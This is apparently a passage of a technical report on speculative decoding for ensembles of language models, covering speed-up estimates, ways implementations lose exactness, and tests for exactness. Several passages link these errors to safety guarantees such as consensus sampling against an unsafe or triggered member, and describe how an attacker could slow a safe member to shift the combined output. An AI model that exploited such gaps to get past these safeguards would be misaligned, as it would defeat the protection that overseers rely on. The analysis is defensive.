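### Members on different machines

If the verifying models are too large for one machine or belong to different organisations, each check has to cross a network. The following estimate is calculated, not measured.

Suppose a check takes 20 milliseconds, exchanging messages with the members takes another 20, and a student step takes 1. The plain ensemble needs 40 milliseconds per token. With the student, a round with four student steps takes 4 + 20 + 20 = 44 milliseconds and yields 3.36 tokens at α = 0.8, or one token every 13 milliseconds. The speed-up is 3.06, compared with 2.80 without the message delay. The student is more useful on a slow network because the program waits for messages once per round instead of once per token.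 This requires the student to run on the machine that coordinates the members.

The amount of data can cancel this advantage. Under the product, minimum, median and consensus rules, every member has to send its full distribution for every position. At 200 kilobytes per distribution, each member sends one megabyte per round for five positions, which takes 8 milliseconds at one gigabit per second. Three members sharing that connection need 24 milliseconds. Under the plain average, a member can first send only its probabilities for the drafted tokens, then one full distribution for the position where the program draws a token, but this requires a second exchange.

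### Members that propose for one another

Fu and colleagues ran the experiments closest to this arrangement, with one ensemble member in the student's role. Their plain ensemble runs its members one after another, so combining n models takes n times as long as running one, according to their summary for a general audience.

A full-size member is a slow proposer. With two equal members, drafting γ tokens takes γ passes and checking them takes one more, while the plain ensemble uses two passes per token. The round also lacks the extra token that a separate student allows. By their formula, the speed-up is

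2(1 − α^γ) / ((1 − α)(γ + 1)).

At α = 0.8, this never exceeds 1.22, which it reaches with drafts of three tokens. To use the token that would otherwise be lost, the members take turns:

1. The first member drafts one or more tokens.
2. The second member scores them and, in the same pass, draws one further token from its own distribution.
3. The program tests the draft against the combined distribution. If every token passes, the second member's token becomes the start of the next draft, which that member may continue.
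4. The first member scores the new draft, draws a further token in the same pass, and the roles change again.
5. After a rejection, the program discards the waiting token and a fixed default member starts a new draft.

With more than two members, each pass scores all the waiting tokens and adds a new one. The program tests a token after all members have scored it.

Suppose that k equal members draft one token at a time. The next token needs one more pass after an acceptance and k passes after a rejection. With an acceptance rate of α, a token therefore takes k − (k − 1)α passes on average, and the speed-up is k/(k − (k − 1)α). For two members, this agrees with Fu and colleagues' formula; the extension to more members is this report's own derivation. At α = 0.8, the speed-up is 1.67 for two members and 2.14 for three.

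Fu and colleagues tested equally weighted averages of two or three models at temperature 1 on programming, school mathematics, general knowledge questions and news summaries. One pair combined Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2. The other pairs combined a general Qwen2.5 model with its programming version, and the group of three added a mathematics version. The table gives speeds relative to the plain ensemble.

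| Members | Method | Code | Mathematics | Knowledge | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | One proposer | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| | Taking turns | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Two Qwen2.5, 3B | One proposer | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| | Taking turns | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| Two Qwen2.5, 1.5B | One proposer | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| | Taking turns | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
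| Three Qwen2.5, 1.5B | One proposer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Taking turns | 1.85 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.27 |

The lowest speed-ups measured for taking turns are 1.34 with two members and 1.27 with three, close to the theoretical minimums of 1.33 and 1.29. These minimums hold because a member's acceptance rate is at least its weight in the average. Acceptance was probably well above its minimum, since the members are closely related models, so software overhead may have used up part of the gain.

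Fu and colleagues varied the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 for two of the pairs. When the two members had unequal weights, taking turns was still at least 1.5 times the speed of the plain ensemble on code and mathematics. The draft length made little difference for members of similar size, because every additional proposal required another compute-intensive pass.

They also tested contrastive decoding, where the small member of each pair proposed most of the tokens. These ranges cover the same four tasks:

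| Small and large member | Temperature | One proposer | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 0 | 1.52–2.04 | 1.61–2.23 |
| | 1 | 1.07–1.55 | 1.18–1.65 |
| Llama 2, 68M and 7B | 0 | 0.93–1.62 | 1.26–1.68 |
| | 1 | 0.94–1.23 | 1.11–1.37 |
| OPT, 125M and 13B | 0 | 0.97–1.47 | 2.61–3.95 |
| | 1 | 1.47–2.11 | 1.69–2.16 |

The OPT results at temperature 0 are hard to explain. Taking turns raised the speed-up on summaries from 1.40 to 3.95. This method can add at most one token per pass of the large member, so some other difference between the runs must have contributed. Fu and colleagues' headline range of 1.11 to 2.23 leaves these results out.

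### A separate student compared with the alternatives

A separate student keeps the extra token without any exchange of roles. At α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this token raises the yield from 2.95 to 3.36 tokens per check. When three members run one after another, the speed-up is 3.15 with a student and 2.14 with members that take turns drafting at the same acceptance rate. A student would need an acceptance rate of about 0.6 to match the 2.14. These figures are untested predictions from the formulas.

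If equal members run in parallel, having them take turns proposing tokens has no advantage. The plain ensemble then produces a token in the time of one pass, and a full-size proposer can't propose tokens any faster. Only a proposer faster than the members can help here.

When the target is a plain average of its members, picking one member at random for each token is a simpler alternative to using the student. With three equal members that would otherwise run one after another, this takes one pass per token instead of three. It is therefore about three times as fast as the plain ensemble, if the chosen member needs no extra time to read the tokens it has missed.

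This is faster than any result for averages in Fu and colleagues' table, and a student with α = 0.8 and γ = 4 would improve on it by only 5%. A student can help more with the other rules, where picking one member at random doesn't work, and with an average whose members run in parallel, where picking one at random saves no time.

### Direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have combined a distilled student, a target made of several models and an exact random check. The 68-million-parameter proposer in Fu and colleagues' contrastive test, for example, was part of the target and had not been trained to imitate the combined target.

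The nearest other evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, whose method has the best member draft five tokens and the others score them in one pass, each on its own processor. The program keeps a drafted token if all the other members would also have chosen it, or if its average probability is above one half. Otherwise, it combines the distributions and takes the most probable token, unless a mismatch between tokenizers makes combining unsafe. When Yun and colleagues added this selection to UniTE, the program combined distributions at about 5% of tokens on mathematics and 15% on general questions.

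On MATH500, generation took about as long as with a single model, even for answers of several hundred tokens. This fits the limit for full-size proposers, which can't make generation faster than a single member. But the method picks every token without random sampling and skips the combination at many positions, so it doesn't sample from a fixed r. Its speed shows that several models can check a draft with little delay when each has its own hardware, but not how often a distilled student's random proposals would be accepted.

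A direct test would need members with a common tokenizer and a combination rule, such as the minimum or the product, for which picking one member at random doesn't work. It should compare the student both with members that take turns and with the plain ensemble, and report the length of a round separately from the acceptance rate.

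## Where implementations lose exactness

The proof that checking a draft preserves r assumes that the program uses the true d and r at every position it tests. A running system can violate this assumption and still produce fluent text. Some violations come from bugs, rounding or lost connections, and others are deliberate trades of exactness for speed or accuracy.

### Recorded probabilities that differ from the real ones

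Suppose the student draws its proposals from d = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), but the program has recorded the values for A and B the wrong way round. With the plain average as the target, the check then works as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True student | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Recorded student | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target, r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
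| Probability of passing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.825 |
| Added by replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Output | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 1 |

The output is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from r, the same as the distance between the true and the recorded student distributions. The error at one position can never exceed that distance. This is because the check turns proposals into output tokens by a random procedure that yields r when the proposals follow the recorded distribution, and applying the same random procedure to two distributions never moves them further apart. Over a longer text, the errors can add up to at most the number of tokens times the largest error at any position.

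Sampling settings can easily cause this bug. Suppose the student always proposes its most likely token, A, but the program still records the proposal probabilities of A, B, C and D as (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A is then accepted 75% of the time, D replaces it the other 25%, and B and C never appear. Always proposing A would be harmless if the program recorded (1, 0, 0, 0).

Updating the student between drafting and checking has the same effect if the program recomputes d with the new version. Compressing the student's probabilities can also have this effect. *X-CoSD* (2026) describes earlier systems that reduce communication between a small and a large model by checking only uncertain tokens, one of which also sends only the k largest of the small model's probabilities. The recorded d is then wrong unless the small model also draws from the shortened list. Skipping checks also loses exactness,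 because the unchecked tokens follow d instead of r.

### Temperature and truncation before or after combining

A program can apply the sampling temperature to each member and then combine the results, or combine first and apply the temperature to r. These are different targets for most rules. At T = 0.5, the three members of the running example give:

| Rule | Temperature before combining | Temperature after combining | Distance |
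|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.321, 0.321, 0.025, 0.333) | (0.321, 0.321, 0.036, 0.321) | 0.011 |
| Normalised product | (0.362, 0.362, 0.059, 0.218) | the same | 0 |
| Minimum | (0.225, 0.225, 0.225, 0.325) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.075 |
| Consensus, s = 2 | (0.42, 0.42, 0.073, 0.087) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 |

The order never matters for the product, because raising a product to a power is the same as raising each factor to it.

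The order of truncating and combining does matter for the product under top-p truncation, a common setting that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.65, if each member is truncated first, the first two keep A and B, and the third keeps only D. No token survives in all three, so the product is zero everywhere and there is nothing to sample. Truncating after combining leaves A, B and D with probabilities 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28.

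Neither order is wrong, but a risk limit relative to the members' probabilities applies to the probabilities the program uses. With p = 0.9, rescaling can raise a surviving token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.9, and these factors multiply over a long text, as they do for the token-level minimum. A risk measured for a member without truncation therefore doesn't apply to the truncated member.

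### Members with different vocabularies

Mismatched vocabularies can force a member to continue from a fragment it would not have produced, as in the earlier "Sofia" example. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the size of the effect with the text "Hello wor". OLMo2-1B gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but if the text ends with the separate token " wor", it gives "ld" only 0.0005. A program that re-encodes one member's text for another can create such splits at every boundary.

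Their solution is to convert every member into a model of bytes, the units in which computers store text. The program lists all the token sequences the tokenizer could have produced that cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends past its end. It computes the probability of each sequence, groups the sequences by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. After "Hello wor", for example, the sequence that ends in " world" counts toward the byte "l". The list stays short because the tokenization of earlier text is already settled. In their test, conditioning on a text took 24.24 tokens of computation on average, compared with 23.51 without the conversion. A program that generates byte by byte does this extra computation for each byte.

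Hayase and colleagues call the method exact, except that it ignores the small probability models give to token sequences the tokenizer would never produce. The other feasible methods in their comparison either ignore it too or only approximate the distribution. The only method that does neither would have needed about 10^30 tokens of computation. They expect no significant difference in practice between the methods they count as exact, but acknowledge that each samples from a slightly different distribution.

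*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) suggests a faster variant for members that share many tokens, which predicts over the largest set of tokens common to all the vocabularies. If tokens average four bytes, predicting bytes takes four times as many steps as predicting tokens. The choice of units doesn't change a single model's statistics, but it can change the result of combining models. In the earlier example with the outputs XU, XV and YW, suppose that each letter is a byte and each pair is one token. Taking the minimum over tokens gives XU a probability of 1/12, while taking it byte by byte gives 1/4. Chan and colleagues also combine their members in byte space.

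A student whose vocabulary differs from that of the members is an easier case, because the target stays fixed. Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*, prove that three methods are exact:

- **Vocabulary intersection.** The student proposes only tokens that the target also has. If it gives a, b and c one third each and the target lacks c, the program changes the student to one half each for a and b, then runs the standard check.
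- **Exact matching of text.** The program re-encodes the draft in the target's tokens, then applies the same draw-and-match test as *ReAnchor*.
- **Rejection sampling on text.** The program computes how likely the student was to write a given string and uses that in the acceptance test. The computation grows quickly with the length of the student's tokens.

Some tokenizers also alter text, for example by merging repeated spaces. Timor and colleagues found that these changes considerably lowered acceptance under exact matching, so they realign the two token sequences after each round. The output is still a sequence of the target's own tokens. They tested single targets, but the first two methods need only r over a fixed vocabulary, so they also work for a combined target whose members share a vocabulary.

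| Step | Does it preserve the intended distribution? |
|---|---|
| Restricting the student to shared tokens | Yes |
| Matching or rejection sampling on text | Yes |
| Converting members to bytes with Hayase and colleagues' method | Yes, except for probability on impossible token sequences |
| Re-encoding one member's text for another | No |
| Merging vocabularies or mapping them into a shared numerical space | No, these are heuristics that define a target of their own |

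### Rounding

Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. In the routines that run a model, called kernels, this order depends partly on the number of requests and positions in a pass. A member model can therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same context when it scores five drafted tokens at once than when it scores one.

Many systems store numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which can only represent multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If a logit comes out as 20.125 instead of 20, the token's odds rise by 13%, and a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.327.

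Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0, which should give identical answers, and got 80 different ones. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. vLLM's documentation describes its speculative sampling as lossless up to hardware precision and warns that batch size can change the probabilities.

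The random numbers in the check have limited precision too. A common type of generator returns multiples of 2^−24, including zero. If the program accepts a token when the random number u ≤ r(x)/d(x), a token with r(x) = 0 passes whenever u is zero, about once in 17 million tests. Requiring u < r(x)/d(x) fixes that case, but a token with a ratio of one in a billion still passes about once in 17 million tests, roughly 60 times too often.

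### A member that doesn't answer

When a member times out, a program that combines the remaining distributions changes the target without warning. If p3 drops out of the plain average, r becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), at a distance of 0.2 from the original. If p1 drops out, D rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

A missing member affects the consensus rule more. With s = 2 and only p2 and p3 left, the average of the two lowest probabilities is the plain average of both, and D rises from 1/6 to 0.4. The rule is now valid only if both remaining members are safe, and p3 may not be. To keep the original assumption valid, the program has to count the missing member as one of the safe ones and lower s to 1, which gives D 0.25 after rescaling. Waiting or abstaining avoids the problem. Otherwise, an attacker who can slow down a safe member, perhaps with a prompt that takes it unusually long to process, could choose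 the target.

### Relaxed checks

Some designers deliberately give up exactness because the standard check rejects many harmless tokens. For a single target p and a proposer q, the simplest relaxation is to check drafts against the blend w·p + (1 − w)·q, as described earlier. In the running example, setting w = 0.5 raises acceptance from 0.8 to 0.9 but introduces an error of 0.1. At a single position, no relaxed check can have a smaller error at the same acceptance rate, because the rejection rate and the error always add up to at least TV(q, p).

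*DIVERSED* varies the weight w from token to token. A small network computes w from the internal states of both models, and training rewards correct answers and high acceptance. The table compares *DIVERSED* with the exact check at temperature 1. Scores are accuracy for mathematics and code, and overlap with a reference text for summaries.

| Target and proposer | Task | Acceptance, exact | Acceptance, relaxed | Score, exact | Score, relaxed |
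|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 1B | School mathematics | 45% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama, 8B and 1B | Code | 26% | 85% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 0.6B | School mathematics | 60% | 76% | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 0.6B | Code | 59% | 81% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 4B | One-sentence summaries | 36% | 63% | 8.3 | 7.2 |

Quality mostly holds on the task used for training but drops on a different one. With the Llama pair, a network trained on news summaries kept acceptance on school mathematics at 73%, but accuracy fell to 62%. Training the proposer for each task while keeping the exact check also helped in some cases. It raised the Llama pair's acceptance on mathematics from 45% to 66% with no loss of accuracy, but lowered the Qwen3 pair's acceptance on code from 59% to 12%.

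*MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the check only where the target's two highest logits are close. It accepts a drafted token if it is the target's first choice, or if it is the second choice and its logit is more than 0.9 times that of the first. Otherwise, it outputs the first choice. At temperature 1, EAGLE-3 with the standard check was on average 3.24 times as fast as ordinary generation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 2.95 times as fast for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. MARS raised these speed-ups to 4.00 and 3.42. With an independent 0.6-billion-parameter proposer for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the speed-up on school mathematics rose from 2.15 to 2.70.

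Song and colleagues call the method lossy and report small changes in quality. Average scores on a chat benchmark changed by at most 0.18 points. Translation scores were almost unchanged for two Qwen3 models but fell from 22.6 to 21.5 for Vicuna-13B. On school mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 sometimes did better than with ordinary sampling. With drafts of nine tokens, it scored 89%, compared with 86% for ordinary sampling. This is probably because restricting the rule to the target's top two tokens acts like lowering the temperature. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.2 scored 93%.

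The threshold on logits is also a questionable measure of indecision. Logits of 20 and 18.2 have a ratio of 0.91, so the rule accepts the second token, although it is only a sixth as likely as the first. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the ratio to 0.82, so the rule rejects the token. An aggregate of several models has probabilities but often no logits of its own. Using the logarithms of its probabilities instead would make the rule accept every second choice, because these logarithms are negative and their ratio is therefore never below 1.

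### Drafting and checking without a fixed target

Other methods use the draft-and-check loop to get better answers from several models. In *Speculate, then Collaborate*, Wang, Azmat and colleagues (2025) present CoSD, in which one model drafts its most likely tokens and an assistant model chooses its own token at each position. The assistant's token replaces the drafted one if the two differ, the drafting model gave its token a probability below 0.5, and the assistant's probability for its own token is more than half the drafting model's probability for the drafted one. A variant uses a small decision tree instead of these thresholds.

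CoSD averaged 52.4 points over five benchmarks for one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 49.6 for averaging their probabilities and 50.8 for the better model alone. For a general model and its mathematics version, CoSD scored 52.2 and averaging scored 45.9. CoSD took 132 milliseconds per token, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' version of speculative decoding. When one model was much stronger than the other, the stronger model alone scored 37.1 and CoSD scored 35.7. Wang and colleagues also show a case where a confident wrong answer from the assistant model replaced a correct one.

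That failure matters for safety. In the running example, the student's first choice is A, with probability 0.4. If p3 is the assistant, the 0.7 probability it gives D satisfies all three conditions, so the output is always D, whereas a plain average would produce D 30% of the time. *Beyond the Target* (2026) replaces the fixed conditions with a policy that chooses which model's token to keep at each disagreement, so its output doesn't follow a prescribed combination either.

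*SpecEM* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has every model draft a segment of up to ten tokens. All the models score all the segments, SpecEM keeps the one with the highest weighted score, and models whose segments win more comparisons count for more in later rounds. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, SpecEM scored 73.0 on MMLU, 1.5 points above the best member, but 71.6 on an instruction-following test, 0.7 points below it. Leaving out the weakest model raised the instruction-following score to 75.5. A full answer took about 20% longer than with the slowest single model.

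SpecEM scores a segment by averaging over its tokens, which can hide one very unlikely token. If we treat the scores as probabilities, nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001 average 0.81, while ten tokens at 0.8 average 0.80. SpecEM ranks the first segment higher, although a model that gives these probabilities is 277 times less likely to generate it than the second. If the unlikely token is the harmful part, the low probabilities the members give it have little effect on the segment's score.

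The argument for both methods is that users want good answers, and a prescribed distribution is only one way to get them. This is reasonable for someone who combines models for accuracy and can measure it on the intended tasks. However, with these methods nobody can write down the probability of an output as a chosen function of the members' probabilities, so a limit such as R-robustness cannot be applied.

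### Why small errors matter more for risk than for quality

Let ε be the total variation distance between the actual distribution of complete outputs and the intended one. If a benchmark gives each answer between 0 and 1 point, the expected score changes by at most ε. An ε of 0.001 therefore changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

The same inequality applies to a set of harmful outputs. If the intended distribution limits their probability to one in a million, the actual limit is one in a million plus ε. With ε = 0.001, harmful outputs may be about a thousand times as likely as the guarantee allows. Keeping ε below one in a million over 1,000 tokens would require an average error below one in a billion per token.

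How much an error raises the probability of harmful outputs depends on its source. Rounding a logit multiplies a token's odds, so a probability of one in a million may become 1.13 in a million. These factors can build up over a long text, but a rare token stays rare at each step. Recording the wrong probability for the student's proposal can have a much larger effect. Suppose r(D) is one in a million and the student proposes D once in a thousand tokens, but the program records the student's probability as one in a million. The program then accepts every proposed D, and D appears in the output a thousand times too often. Blending in the student's distribution also adds probability. With a weight of 0.1 on that student, D appears about once in 10,000 tokens.

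### Testing for exactness

Developers can test the acceptance code on a small made-up vocabulary, where r is known. In the swapped-record example above, 1,000 draws should contain about 300 As, with a standard deviation of 14.5, but the error would raise the count to about 400. Detecting a shift of 0.001 in the same probability would take about two million draws. With a vocabulary this small, developers can find the error without sampling by adding up the accepted and replaced shares for every token, as in the table.

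With real models, complete outputs hardly ever repeat, so comparing their frequencies is impractical. A better test uses the distribution r stored at each position. The program arranges the vocabulary in a fixed order, adds up the probabilities under r of all tokens before the one it produced, and adds a random fraction of that token's own probability. If the output follows r, the resulting numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This test can't detect an error in r itself, such as leaving out one of the combined models. To detect such errors, developers have to recompute r from all the models in a separate program.

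Comparing outputs at temperature 0 with and without the student finds errors in positions or stored states, but it doesn't exercise the random part of the acceptance test. Benchmark scores can reveal large errors but easily miss small ones. In *DIVERSED*, exact speculative sampling and ordinary generation differed by a point in either direction on school mathematics, as one would expect from chance alone. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, their version of speculative decoding solved 14% of 164 programming problems, while the target alone solved 31%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. As they describe their acceptance test, it divides the draft model's probability by the assistant's, the reverse of the standard ratio, and uses each model's probability for its own token instead of both models' probabilities for the drafted token.

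None of these tests can certify that a rare event is rare enough. If an event doesn't occur in n independent outputs, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million outputs with no failures, and the result holds only for the test's mix of prompts. It doesn't cover a trigger phrase missing from the test, or an error that appears only at one batch size. The tester must also recognise the event, which is impossible for the hidden messages that motivate consensus sampling.

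The program itself has to ensure that sampling stays exact in rare cases. It can store d in the same step that draws the token, label each draft with the student's version, and count the members' responses before combining them. If a check fails, it can discard the draft and restart the round, or abstain if a member does not respond.
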